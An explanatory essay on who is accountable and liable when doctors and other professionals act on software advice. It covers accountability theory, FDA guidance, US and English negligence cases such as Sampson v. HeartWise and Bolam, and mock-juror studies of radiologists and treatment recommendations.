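# Human accountability for decisions made with software advice in medicine and other hierarchical professions

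## Who answers to whom when software advises a professional

Doctors, nurses, insurance reviewers, lawyers and public officials now make many decisions about individual people with advice from software. A program warns that a patient is getting worse, or estimates the risk that a benefit claim is fraudulent, and a person decides what to do. Laws and institutions still mostly hold that person accountable for the result. If a prescription harms a patient, the employer, the regulator and perhaps a court will ask the doctor who signed it to explain, regardless of what the software advised.

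Hospitals are a useful example of accountability for software-advised decisions because the person who reads the advice, the person who acts on it and the person who answers for the decision often hold different ranks and may not be in the same building.

### What accountability is made of

In everyday speech, "accountable" is mostly a word of praise. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, complained that the concept had come to resemble "a dustbin filled with good intentions". He proposed a narrow definition that an observer could check against the facts, in which accountability is a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor is a person or organisation obliged to explain and justify some conduct. The forum is whoever has standing to question the actor and pass judgement, such as a superior, a court, a professional body or an auditor. The actor may then face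 consequences.

Accountability works in stages. For example, a surgeon whose patient has died first tells a hospital inquiry what happened and why. The inquiry then examines this account and reaches a judgment, which may have consequences for the surgeon.

Scholars have disagreed about whether the last part, the possibility of consequences, belongs in the definition, since explaining and debating might seem enough. Bovens kept it because he thought that possibility, even if no one imposes any consequences, separates being held to account from merely passing on information. He preferred "consequences" to "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but still get people redress, and because forums sometimes give rewards. On this definition, a hospital that publishes its death rates is transparent but not yet accountable, because no particular forum is questioning it. A direct order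 is not a form of accountability either, because it controls what a subordinate does without requiring an explanation.

### Cause, duty, liability and blame

Several other relations go by the name of responsibility, and arguments about software tend to slide from one to another. Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, sort them into four senses that they take from the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart. With accountability added, and an example for each, the list runs:

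- Causal responsibility is being a cause of what happened. A faulty blood analyser can cause a wrong dose, though nobody would ask the analyser to explain itself.
- An assigned duty (Hart's "role-responsibility") comes with a job. A pharmacist has the duty to check doses before anything has gone wrong.
- Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or bear a penalty for harm. A hospital may have to pay for a negligent surgeon's mistake even if its managers did nothing wrong.
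- Moral responsibility is deserving blame or praise. A doctor who ignores a call out of dislike for the patient deserves blame even if nobody ever finds out.
- Accountability is having to answer to someone. A surgeon must explain a death to the inquiry even after a faultless operation.

Porter and colleagues count something as a cause if it is a necessary element in some set of conditions that together were enough to produce the outcome. A single death can therefore have many causes, including a staffing rota or a setting in a program. Causing a death in this sense does not alone make anyone liable or blameworthy. Liability for negligence also requires a legal duty, a breach of it, and harm of the kind that the duty covers. Moral responsibility requires that the person could have chosen otherwise (the control condition) and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow (the knowledge condition).

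A hospital that pays damages for harm its surgeon caused seems to be an exception, and *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on modelling responsibility for safety-critical AI, treats it as one because an employer can be vicariously responsible without having contributed to the harm. Someone's conduct must still have caused the injury.

In this scheme, software can be a cause and can have tasks. Porter and colleagues argue that it cannot be liable, because no legal system recognises an AI system as a legal person, or morally responsible, because it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Only people or institutions can therefore be blamed or held liable for a bad recommendation.

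Unlike moral responsibility, accountability as Bovens defines it does not require control or knowledge. A forum can call someone to account, and penalize them, for an outcome they could neither foresee nor prevent. Most of the problems with software advice start with this difference between accountability and moral responsibility.

### What the software leaves to the person

Decision support is software that gives a professional a recommendation, score or alert about a particular case and leaves the decision to that person. The category is older than the current wave of AI and includes plain reminders and drug-interaction warnings as well as statistical models. Accountability depends on how much of the decision is still open when the advice arrives, which varies a good deal among the common forms.

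Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's own organs and can kill within days. An alert that a patient may have sepsis leaves the diagnosis, treatment and timing to staff. But somebody has already decided how ill a patient must look before the alert appears, and staff see nothing about patients who fall just short of that threshold. A score, such as a 30% chance of sepsis, lets the reader choose the threshold. A recommendation specifies an action, such as starting a particular antibiotic, so the clinician only has to agree or find a reason to differ. A drafted order goes further by filling in the drug, dose and timing, and it may take one click to sign but several to change.

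The US Food and Drug Administration's guidance *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains which software for health professionals is not regulated as a medical device. Among other conditions, the software must inform a professional's judgement without replacing or directing it, and the professional must be able to review the basis of the recommendation independently. A ranked list of treatment options can qualify, but a single specific instruction does not. However, the agency says that it will not enforce its requirements where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), by lawyers at the firm Covington, points out that this enforcement policy does not change the agency's reading of the statute, and that the guidance gives no method for judging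 when one option is "clinically appropriate".

The FDA considers urgency as well as wording. It does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to examine the reasons behind the advice. For example, it would apply the lenient policy to a program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble, but would continue to regulate the same program if it predicted an event within 24 hours. *Clinical decision support* (2026), from the medical blog DocNotes, interprets the guidance as also keeping software that detects sepsis from real-time data under regulation. The agency is in effect accepting that human review is a weaker safeguard when the clinician has to hurry.

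### How common such advice is

The American Medical Association's press release *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026) put the share of physicians who use AI in their practices at 81%, up from 38% in 2023. The figure comes from the most recent large survey of American doctors, the association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, which describes the 81% as "any awareness or use". It combines the 72% of respondents who named at least one use in their own practice with the 9% who were unsure what AI their practice offered. The 2023 figure counted only doctors who named a use, so 72% is the fairer comparison, though still a loose one because the survey's list of uses has grown.

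Much of this use is administrative or close to it. The most common use was summarizing research and standards of care, at 39%, followed by drafting discharge instructions, care plans and progress notes at 30%, and documentation such as billing codes and visit notes at 28%. Assistive diagnosis, the use closest to decision support, was at 17%, up from 12% in 2024. The line between administrative use and advice is blurred, because a doctor who reads a summary of treatment standards with one patient in mind is taking advice about that patient. Still, far fewer doctors let AI advise them on a diagnosis than the headline figure suggests.

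The survey ran in January and February 2026 and drew 1,692 physicians, of whom 1,342 answered the question about use. They took part voluntarily, and nobody checked their accounts of their own habits against what their hospitals had installed. The survey did not cover nurses, who are often the first to see an alert. When the association asked physicians which regulatory action would most increase their trust in AI, 31% ranked clear liability frameworks first, and that option had the best average rank of the seven.

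### The ward example

In an invented case set in an English hospital, a sepsis alert appears on a nurse's screen at three in the morning for a patient who had bowel surgery two days earlier. The nurse repeats the patient's observations and calls the junior doctor, who is covering four wards. The junior doctor can start antibiotics and fluids at once, order tests and wait, or override the alert and do neither. The consultant, the senior doctor who answers for the ward, is at home and reachable by phone. A company built the software using records from other hospitals. The hospital bought it two years ago and chose the level of risk at which alerts appear.

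| Party | Answers to | Can know | Can control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse | Employer, nursing regulator, patient and family | How the patient looks and has changed overnight | Repeat checks; whom to call and how urgently |
| Junior doctor | Consultant, employer, medical regulator, patient, a court if there is a claim | The examination, the notes, what the screen shows | Tonight's treatment; whether to wake the consultant |
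| Consultant | Employer, medical regulator, patient, a court | What the junior doctor reports; how past alerts on the ward turned out | The plan, if someone calls; how the ward supervises juniors |
| Hospital | Health service regulators, courts, patients who complain | How often alerts are wrong across all wards, if anyone counts | Purchase, alert level, staffing, switching the software off |
| Company | The hospital under its contract, the device regulator, possibly a court | Design, training data and test results, but nothing about tonight's patient | The model, its updates and its warnings |

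The patient has the most at stake but is the weakest forum. A patient or a relative can ask questions and form a judgement, but usually someone else, such as the employer, a regulator or a court, has to impose the consequences. Bovens's definition allows for this, since the forum need not impose them itself. The patient is in an even weaker position towards the company because, as Porter and colleagues note, a contract normally creates duties only between those who signed it, and here the hospital and the company signed it.

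The junior doctor has the opposite difficulty of answering to several forums, each with its own idea of good conduct. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. The employer may ask whether the doctor followed the sepsis protocol, while the regulator looks at professional standards and a court applies the law of negligence. Waiting for test results could be acceptable to one of them but not to another.

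Anyone investigating the case afterwards faces the problem of many hands, because many people contributed to the outcome. Bovens describes four ways for a forum to deal with it. It can hold the organisation to account as a body, as a patient does by suing the hospital. It can hold the person at the top of the hierarchy to account, who on this ward is the consultant. It can treat every member as answerable for the whole, which he thinks suits only small bodies of equals. Or it can judge each person by their own contribution, as disciplinary tribunals for doctors try to do. Bovens considers this last approach much the fairest, but it requires working out what each person could have done. The table suggests that this is difficult when the decision depends partly on an alert level the hospital chose and a model the company trained.

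Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, examined this difficulty in a real sepsis program, the AI Clinician. Researchers at Imperial College London had built it from past patient records, but clinicians were not yet using it to treat patients. It takes 48 items from the electronic record and recommends doses of fluids, and of drugs that raise blood pressure, for each four-hour period. The clinician makes the final choice, and so has control and knowledge of that choice, but cannot control how the program reaches its recommendation and often cannot find out. The record also leaves things out, so the program might recommend more fluid for a patient who is already visibly waterlogged.

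Habli and colleagues conclude that a clinician in this position has two bad options. Forming an independent opinion takes time and leaves the software adding little, while accepting the advice blindly gives up the control and knowledge that would justify blaming the clinician. That choice seems too stark for the alert on the ward, which can help just by getting a doctor to the bedside an hour sooner, even if the doctor then ignores it and thinks afresh. It fits recommendations and drafted orders much better, since their purpose is to save the doctor some of the thinking. The developers and safety engineers are not the obvious people to blame instead, because they cannot foresee every clinical situation in which staff will use the program. Habli and colleagues find that no one involved robustly meets the traditional conditions of moral responsibility for its recommendations.

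In the UK, the General Medical Council's *Artificial intelligence and innovative technologies* makes doctors responsible for the decisions they take when using AI, and expects whoever created, tested or updated a tool to remain responsible for that part of the work. The Medical Council of New Zealand's *Guidance on using artificial intelligence in patient care* states that doctors remain responsible for all their clinical decisions and actions. Neither document settles what happens when an alert is wrong and a junior doctor had decent reasons to believe it.

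British institutions were still debating that case in 2026. In *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the Professional Standards Authority, which oversees the UK's health regulators, listed the professional, the employing hospital trust, the developer and the regulator as candidates under the heading "Who is responsible?". Members of the National AI Commission, which the government set up to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, agreed at their second meeting that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to hospitals adopting the technology.

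## How negligence law treats following or rejecting the advice

Patients who sue over a decision made with software advice will usually sue for negligence, under rules much older than the software. In both the United States and England, the claimant must show that, more likely than not, the defendant owed them a duty of care, breached it, and harmed them by doing so. Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how American courts would probably apply these rules to doctors who use medical AI in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*. They returned to the question in a chapter of the *Research Handbook on Health, AI and the Law* (2024).

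### Duty, breach, causation and harm

Suppose the junior doctor in the ward example overrides the sepsis alert, the patient dies of sepsis the next day, and the family sues.

The doctor's duty is easy to establish, because anyone who treats a patient owes that patient reasonable care. The hospital is normally liable too, as the doctor's employer, but many hospital doctors in the United States are independent contractors, so a patient there may first have to show that the hospital presented the doctor as its own. The software company's duty is less certain. The company has no contract with the patient, but American courts stopped requiring one for negligence claims against manufacturers about a century ago. The patient's family would still have to show that the company had taken on responsibility for what went wrong.

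The alert matters most when the court decides whether the doctor breached the standard of care. That standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same speciality would do with the resources available, and other doctors testify as experts about what that is. Since the alert was part of the information the doctor had, the court can ask what a competent doctor would have done after seeing it. If competent doctors generally follow such alerts, doing so may also be part of the standard. Whether the alert was right does not by itself determine breach, because a competent doctor can examine a patient carefully, find little wrong and still be mistaken.

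Causation depends on what would have happened without the carelessness. If prompt antibiotics save only 40 in 100 patients in this condition, this patient would probably have died anyway, and the claim would normally fail even if the doctor was careless. In a claim against the company, the family would also have to show that an error in the software changed what the doctor did. Price and colleagues expect causation to be especially hard to prove when nobody can readily inspect how a model works.

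A negligence claim requires harm. A doctor who carelessly dismisses a correct alert owes no compensation if the patient is unharmed, although the employer or the regulator can still demand an explanation.

### Eight combinations of advice and decision

Price and colleagues illustrate breach with an invented patient who has chronic migraines. One drug is the standard treatment. Another, approved for cancer patients, may reduce migraines dramatically, but it can have severe side effects and doctors normally avoid it for this purpose. Software built into the patient's record recommends one of the two. The recommendation may be right or wrong for this patient, and the doctor may follow or reject it. For simplicity, the example assumes that the right drug always works and the wrong one always injures the patient.

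| Case | Software recommends | Advice is | Doctor | Patient receives | Outcome | Doctor liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Standard drug | Correct | Follows | Standard drug | Good | No |
| 2 | Standard drug | Correct | Rejects | Non-standard drug | Injury | Probably |
| 3 | Standard drug | Incorrect | Follows | Standard drug | Injury | Probably not |
| 4 | Standard drug | Incorrect | Rejects | Non-standard drug | Good | No |
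| 5 | Non-standard drug | Correct | Follows | Non-standard drug | Good | No |
| 6 | Non-standard drug | Correct | Rejects | Standard drug | Injury | Probably not |
| 7 | Non-standard drug | Incorrect | Follows | Non-standard drug | Injury | Probably |
| 8 | Non-standard drug | Incorrect | Rejects | Standard drug | Good | No |

The doctor is likely to be liable only when the patient receives the non-standard drug and is injured. The doctor prescribes the same wrong drug in cases 2 and 7, rejecting the software's advice in case 2 and following it in case 7, and the legal result is the same. On this reading of the law, the advice does not affect liability.

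Malpractice law usually treats customary care as reasonable care. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (Berz, 2026) explains that relying on custom makes the facts easier to establish and case outcomes easier to predict, and protects defendants from a judge's own biases. But it also means that a doctor who innovates risks liability whenever a patient comes to harm, even if the innovation is better on average.

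In Case 6, the software recommended the better drug, the doctor prescribed the usual one, and the injured patient probably has no claim. Doctors who want to avoid lawsuits therefore have a reason to use the software only to confirm what they would have done anyway. As Price and colleagues point out, that still has some value, since software can find the standard treatment faster than a busy doctor can. But patients then lose any improvement on standard treatment that the software could offer.

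If following the software became customary, the outcomes of cases 6 and 7 could both reverse. The doctor who rejected good advice (case 6) might be liable, and the doctor who followed bad advice (case 7) might have a defence. Price and colleagues expect the change in case 7 to come first, because many American courts protect a doctor who follows the practice of a "respectable minority" of the profession. Once a respectable minority relies on a program, doctors in that minority have a defence in case 7. The same rule can protect doctors in case 6 who keep practising the old way, possibly for years after most of their colleagues have changed.

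The change would probably come one use at a time, since radiologists might rely on programs to read scans long before psychiatrists rely on them to choose drugs. FDA approval or a recommendation in a professional guideline would help show that a practice had become standard, but courts would still look mainly at what competent doctors do. The first doctors to follow unusual advice therefore take the greatest legal risk. Price and colleagues do not expect the standard of care to require doctors to follow the software blindly, even after custom changes. Their example is a program that recommends a very high dose of thalidomide, which is notorious for causing birth defects, for a pregnant patient with mild nausea.

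Custom may also matter less than the table suggests. Some American states now judge doctors by what a reasonable physician would have done, regardless of usual practice. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021), mock jurors gave doctors some credit for following the software as well as for providing standard care.

The scheme works best for a choice between two treatments. It fits a warning less well, because a warning does not propose anything non-standard. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, is more pessimistic about the doctor's position and says that a doctor who rejects a correct recommendation may be liable for disregarding available information. Both views can be right. A doctor who declines to prescribe an unusual drug is following custom, but one who sees a sepsis alert and does not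 check on the patient may be breaking it, because checking on a patient who might be seriously ill is already standard care.

### *Sampson v. HeartWise*

Courts have had few chances to test any of this. When Price and colleagues wrote their 2024 chapter, they knew of no case that directly addressed how using an AI system changes the standard of care. Two American appeals come fairly close, because in each a patient died after a doctor's office relied on a program's output.

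The Supreme Court of Alabama decided the more informative of the two cases, *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation*, in May 2023. Joshua Sampson, who was 29, went for tests on 21 August 2015 at a clinic in Albertville, Alabama, owned by two family doctors, William Nixon and Jeffrey Saylor. Sampson's father had died the previous December, at 56, of a congenital heart defect, and the family wanted to know whether they had inherited it.

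The clinic had licensed a heart-screening programme from a company called HeartWise. Clinic staff ran up to 31 tests and sent the measurements to HeartWise's office in Texas, where employees entered them into the company's software. The software produced a report that classed each result as normal or abnormal. No doctor at HeartWise reviewed the report before it went back to the clinic.

Sampson's report listed the ultrasound of his left ventricle, the heart's main pumping chamber, as within the normal range, based on measurements taken by the clinic's ultrasound technician. According to footnotes in Justia's copy of the opinion, Saylor said in his deposition that nobody had interpreted the ultrasound film before Sampson died. Saylor himself had read the electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and found it normal. One of the family's two experts agreed, but the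 other, a cardiologist, thought the recording was too poor to interpret and would have repeated it.

On 18 September a nurse practitioner went through the report with Sampson and his mother. She advised him to lose weight, exercise and give up tobacco. According to his mother, she also told him in effect that he had "a clean bill of health", and said yes when he asked whether he could go on and live his life. Seventeen days later he collapsed at home and died. A private autopsy attributed the death to an irregular heartbeat caused by hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, a different congenital heart condition from the one his father had been diagnosed with.

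His widow, Alicia Sampson, sued HeartWise, the clinic and both doctors. She accused all of them of negligence, and HeartWise and the clinic of fraud as well. The trial court gave summary judgment to every defendant, which means that it ended the case without a trial. On appeal the Supreme Court of Alabama treated the claims differently:

| Claim | Result on appeal | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, against HeartWise | Dismissal upheld | Interpretation and diagnosis were the doctors' job, and she had no evidence that HeartWise had done its own job badly |
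| Negligence, against the doctors and clinic | Sent back to the trial court | They had never asked for summary judgment on this claim |
| Fraud, against HeartWise | Sent back to the trial court | A jury could find that its website helped persuade Sampson to go |
| Fraud, against the clinic | Dismissal upheld | He was already there for his appointment when he saw the sign and brochures |

The most important part of the ruling for software makers is the reasoning on HeartWise's negligence. HeartWise compared its software to an X-ray, which a doctor orders and then interprets. Its licence agreement left "final decision-making authority with respect to patient care" to the clinic. The widow replied that a mistake in the report could foreseeably injure a patient. The court agreed, but held that HeartWise would be responsible only for mistakes in entering the data or for using inaccurate rules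 to classify the results. She had alleged neither, and had instead accused the company of failing to interpret, diagnose and refer, which the court considered the doctors' work.

The widow's own experts also made a claim against HeartWise difficult. Neither testified that the software should have flagged a problem from the measurements it received. The cardiologist, Joseph Salloum, said that the programme suited people in their fifties and that the clinic should never have put a 29-year-old through it. He added that he was not criticising HeartWise. On appeal the widow argued that HeartWise had designed the programme negligently, but the court noted that her complaint had not alleged this.

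The case was therefore only a partial win for the software company, HeartWise, which still faced the fraud claim. The court did not decide whether HeartWise's advertising was false or had contributed to the death, because the company had not raised those points in the trial court. The court revived the claim against the doctors on a procedural ground, without finding them negligent. One justice would have refused to revive it because the widow had not first asked the trial court to correct its mistake.

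The opinion also leaves open a claim by someone who has evidence that a program's rules were inaccurate. A family could have trouble getting that evidence, since the company holds the rules and the test results. Sampson's doctors were easier to accuse because what they knew about him was in his file. They had his age and could ask about his family history, and either might have prompted a fuller examination regardless of what the report said.

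### *Skounakis v. Sotillo*

A New Jersey appeal court had already considered who can testify that a program's advice was bad. *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?* (Weiss, 2018), an article for the law firm Holland & Knight, describes the case. A doctor named Sotillo prescribed phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant, together with liothyronine, a thyroid hormone, to help Melissa Skounakis lose weight. She died of a blocked coronary artery. Her husband sued Sotillo and Dr. G's Franchising Companies, which had supplied software said to have endorsed the combination.

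His expert, a cardiologist, said that the two drugs were well known to be harmful together and that the program should not have included the combination. The trial court excluded this opinion because the cardiologist was not a software expert, and gave summary judgment to both defendants. In March 2018 the appeal court reversed both decisions. It reasoned that the cardiologist was criticising the recommendation, and that a doctor does not need to understand the code to judge whether two drugs are safe together.

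This helps claimants a good deal, because an ordinary medical expert can usually explain why a recommendation was dangerous, but few can explain how a model arrived at it. The negligence claim against HeartWise would still have failed, because no medical expert had testified that the report was wrong. Like the Alabama court, the New Jersey court found nobody at fault. Weiss points out that it did not consider whether a program has its own standard of care, or how a patient could show that the program caused the harm when only a doctor could prescribe the drugs.

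### The learned intermediary doctrine

Weiss also asked whether a rule from drug litigation could protect the software company. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which almost every American state applies, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn of the drug's dangers by adequately warning the doctor, and doesn't have to warn the patient. If the doctor fails to pass the warning on, the patient's claim is against the doctor.

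*From "assistant" to "autonomous"* (2026), an article on liability for generative AI in misdiagnosis, gives two reasons for the rule. Doctors have the training to turn a general warning into advice for a particular patient, and when courts developed the rule, drug companies had no practical way to warn patients directly.

*Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* (Etkin and Joralemon, 2026) suggests that the rule may protect the maker of software that advises a doctor, because the doctor still makes an independent judgement before anything reaches the patient. It does not protect the maker of a chatbot that advises patients directly, since there is no intermediary. Makers of such chatbots may also face design-defect claims. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, which concerned a companion chatbot rather than a medical one, a federal court held in May 2025 that an AI chatbot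 could count as a product for such a claim. The parties settled before an appeal court could review that ruling.

The doctrine is a defense only to claims that the maker failed to warn. A company that warned doctors properly could still face a claim that its software was badly designed. In practice, the doctor's role in the decision has helped makers against those claims too. Price and colleagues report that most courts have hesitated to apply product liability, which does not require proof of carelessness, to healthcare software. The courts seem to reason that the software only makes recommendations and the physician decides, so it resembles a service more than a product.

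Makers of some medical devices have a further defence. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that premarket approval, the FDA's most demanding review, protects a device's maker from state-law claims challenging the device's safety or effectiveness. But Price and colleagues counted only three AI devices that had gone through that review. Almost all the others had been cleared as substantially equivalent to an existing device, which does not give their makers the same protection.

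The case for treating the doctor as a learned intermediary is much weaker for some software than for drugs. In Weiss's example, the label for liothyronine cautioned against using it for weight loss and prominently warned against combining it with drugs such as phendimetrazine. If the program had recommended the combination but told the doctor to read the label, the software company could argue that it had passed on the warning. That would be a poor excuse, because the program's own recommendation created the danger. Still, the doctor could have found the mistake in a minute by reading the label.

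A doctor often has no such check on an opaque model. *From "assistant" to "autonomous"* argues that with generative AI the developer is better placed than the doctor to detect an error, since a fluent answer with invented evidence can look much like a sound one. A general notice that the software may make mistakes does not help the doctor identify which answers are wrong. The doctrine's original justification, that the doctor can use the warning, holds for a specific warning such as "not tested in patients under 40" but hardly at all for a general disclaimer.

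### The English standard

English law also starts from professional practice, but it expressly allows judges to reject that practice. In *Bolam v Friern Hospital Management Committee* (1957), a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy because the doctor had given him no relaxant drugs and staff had not held him down. Doctors at the time disagreed about both precautions. The court held that a doctor is not negligent if he follows a practice that a responsible body of medical opinion accepts as proper, and the defendants won.

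In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), the House of Lords added that a court could find a doctor negligent even if other doctors supported what she did, when their opinion had no logical basis. A child had died after a doctor failed to arrange for a breathing tube. The Lords found that the opinion supporting her was logical, so the claim failed.

*Bolam* works much like the American respectable-minority rule when applied to the migraine patient. A doctor who follows the software in case 7 has a defence if a responsible body of doctors would have relied on it in the same way. *Bolitho* makes case 6 less secure than it looks in the table, because a judge could in principle decide that ignoring a well-tested program was illogical, however many doctors did it. Berz cites *Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority* (1999) as a sign that courts will examine a failure to use available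 diagnostic technology when the possible harm is serious.

Berz nevertheless argues that a program's better average performance should not be enough to oblige a doctor to follow it. A program that outperforms the average doctor may not outperform the doctor being sued, and the claimant would have to show that it was better for this patient. She proposes instead that a doctor who rejects the advice should have to give a reason, and that mere unease should not count, if the software meets four conditions. It must have regulatory approval, suit the patient, be endorsed by a body such as the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which issues treatment guidance for the health service, and allow the doctor to understand in clinical terms why it made the recommendation.

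Most of this extends what English courts already do, which is to treat compliance with NICE guidance as strong evidence of reasonable care and expect a doctor who departs from it to explain why. The requirement that the doctor understand the reasons is more debatable, because doctors rely on many drugs without knowing their details. Berz replies that a drug has met clear standards of safety and efficacy, whereas approval of an AI system gives no comparable assurance. That is a good argument for testing AI systems better, but a less convincing one for requiring explanations from a system that has already done well in rigorous trials, especially since Berz accepts that explanatory tools can overwhelm doctors as well as help them.

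Following the advice can also be negligent. In Berz's example, a program for detecting brain tumours fails to flag one, the doctor doesn't investigate further, and the delay causes the patient irreversible harm. If NICE has endorsed the program, relying on it is reasonable at first sight. This defence is weaker if the doctor used the program outside its intended scope, if nobody had validated it for similar patients, or if the symptoms suggested a tumour. On this approach, Sampson's doctors would have had to explain why they relied on a screening programme that, according to the cardiologist, was designed for people a generation older.

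In the ward example, an English court would ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have overridden the alert after seeing what the junior doctor saw, and whether that view was logical. It would not lower the standard because the doctor was inexperienced. If the hospital's protocol required a prompt review after every alert, the doctor would need a reason for departing from it, and would be much safer if they had written that reason down at the time.

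Hospitals also have reason to keep records, because English judges can draw conclusions against a party whose failure to keep evidence has left the other side unable to prove its case. In *Keefe v The Isle of Man Steam Packet Company* (2010), an employer had not carried out noise assessments that the law required, so the Court of Appeal took a more favourable view of the worker's evidence. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan* (2012), by contrast, the judge drew no such conclusion from a missing call log because nobody had a duty to keep it. Berz thinks courts could apply the same approach to AI. If a hospital had a duty to save what the software displayed and did not, a judge might be more willing to believe the family's account of the night.

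English judges may soon have to decide claims of this kind. NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name AI use as a possible factor, according to a September 2026 opinion article by Sokol that *Augmentation or erosion?* cites. At that time, no court had ruled on the allegations or decided whether the software or the staff was at fault.

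## How jurors and institutions assign blame in practice

Courts have decided very few claims about software advice, so researchers have studied mock jurors, members of the public who read or watch an invented malpractice case and say how they would decide it. Most real claims settle before trial, but mock jurors' answers still matter because each side negotiates with a likely jury verdict in mind.

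### A missed finding that the software caught

Michael Bernstein, a radiology researcher at Brown University, and his colleagues presented more than 1,300 adults with invented lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed an abnormality on a scan. In one case, the radiologist overlooked bleeding in the brain of a stroke patient. In the other, the radiologist overlooked an abnormality in the chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, AI had also examined the scan and either flagged the abnormality or missed it, and some participants also learned how often the AI made mistakes.

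Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports the results for the brain bleed case, in which the radiologist missed the bleed in every version. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when AI was not mentioned, half when the AI had also missed the bleed, and nearly three-quarters when the AI had found it.

The increase may be fair to the radiologist, because reporting a scan as clear after the software has flagged it can be more careless than doing so without a warning. How much more careless depends on how often the flags are wrong. If four out of five flags are false alarms, a radiologist who dismisses one is usually right, but a juror who knows only that this flag was correct cannot know that.

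Telling participants the AI's error rate made them more lenient toward the radiologist. When the AI had also missed the bleed, the relevant figure was the false omission rate, the share of scans passed as clear by the AI that do contain an abnormality. Giving participants this rate reduced the proportion siding with the patient from half to a third. Error rates also softened judgements of radiologists who had contradicted a correct flag, according to *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, a report in the radiology trade publication AuntMinnie. Bernstein's explanation is that people tend to think of AI as "magic" until someone tells them that it makes mistakes.

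Hindsight probably adds to the effect. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin on how hard it is to defend a missed finding once someone has pointed it out and the jurors can see it for themselves. AI can point out the finding in advance, and some institutions keep its marks permanently with the stored images, according to *Radiologist burnout*, an article on AI and stress in the profession. A patient's lawyer may therefore be able to show the jury exactly what the radiologist disregarded.

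The same group tested whether the way a radiologist works with the AI matters, in a March 2026 study in *Nature Health*. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old who came to an emergency department with signs of a stroke. The treating doctor wanted to give t-PA, a drug that dissolves clots but can worsen bleeding, and first ordered a CT scan to rule out a bleed. The AI flagged the scan as abnormal, but the radiologist reported no bleed, and the drug caused irreversible brain damage.

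AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports how participants judged two versions of a malpractice case. When the radiologist read the scan once, already knowing about the AI's flag, 106 of 142 (74.7%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist read it without the AI and then again after seeing the flag, reaching the same wrong conclusion both times, 74 of 140 (52.9%) did so.

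The lower figure is close to the one for a radiologist working without AI in the earlier study, so the second reading seems to have removed most of the penalty for contradicting a correct flag. But in the second version, unlike the first, the radiologist looked twice and also formed an opinion before seeing the AI's. A hospital organising its reading room would want to know which of these differences influenced the jurors, since the number of readings affects cost more than their order does.

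### Recommended treatments

Tobia and colleagues studied how people judge doctors who receive treatment advice from an AI, using a scenario close to the migraine example in the previous section. A doctor is treating a woman with ovarian cancer, and the hospital's AI recommends either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a non-standard one (4,500 mg). The doctor follows or rejects the advice, and the patient is harmed in every version. Just over 2,000 American adults completed the study in March 2020, and 1,356 passed the checks. Those 1,356 rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision, with higher scores meaning less risk of liability.

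Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the experiment with new American participants and extended it to Germany. German courts usually rely on medical experts whom the judge appoints, so the researchers recruited physicians as well as laypeople there. The average ratings were:

| Advice and decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults, 2023 | German physicians, 2023–24 |
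|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, followed | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Non-standard dose, followed | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Non-standard dose, rejected | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Standard dose, rejected | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

In a 2020 experiment by Tobia and colleagues, jurors judged a doctor who followed AI advice to give a non-standard dose slightly more favorably than one who rejected that advice and gave the usual dose. If jurors cared only about customary care, they would have judged the first doctor more harshly. The researchers concluded that jurors give credit both for standard care and for following the AI, and that the law may therefore discourage the use of medical AI less than scholars had feared.

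The replication supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Participants in all three new samples still rated following standard advice higher than rejecting it, but among Americans the gap had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71. The American gap between following and rejecting non-standard advice had almost disappeared. Tacconelli and colleagues call these two choices "equivalent", though their test could rule out only a difference of medium size or larger. The German physicians were more lenient than either group of laypeople and rated following non-standard advice as highly as following standard advice. A court-appointed expert might therefore judge a doctor who tries something unusual on the software's recommendation less harshly than a jury would.

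The patient came to harm in every case that participants rated, so the advice was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever the doctor rejected it. Participants may have been rewarding obedience to the AI, or they may have been reacting to a doctor who rejected correct advice. Real doctors do not know in advance whether the advice is right.

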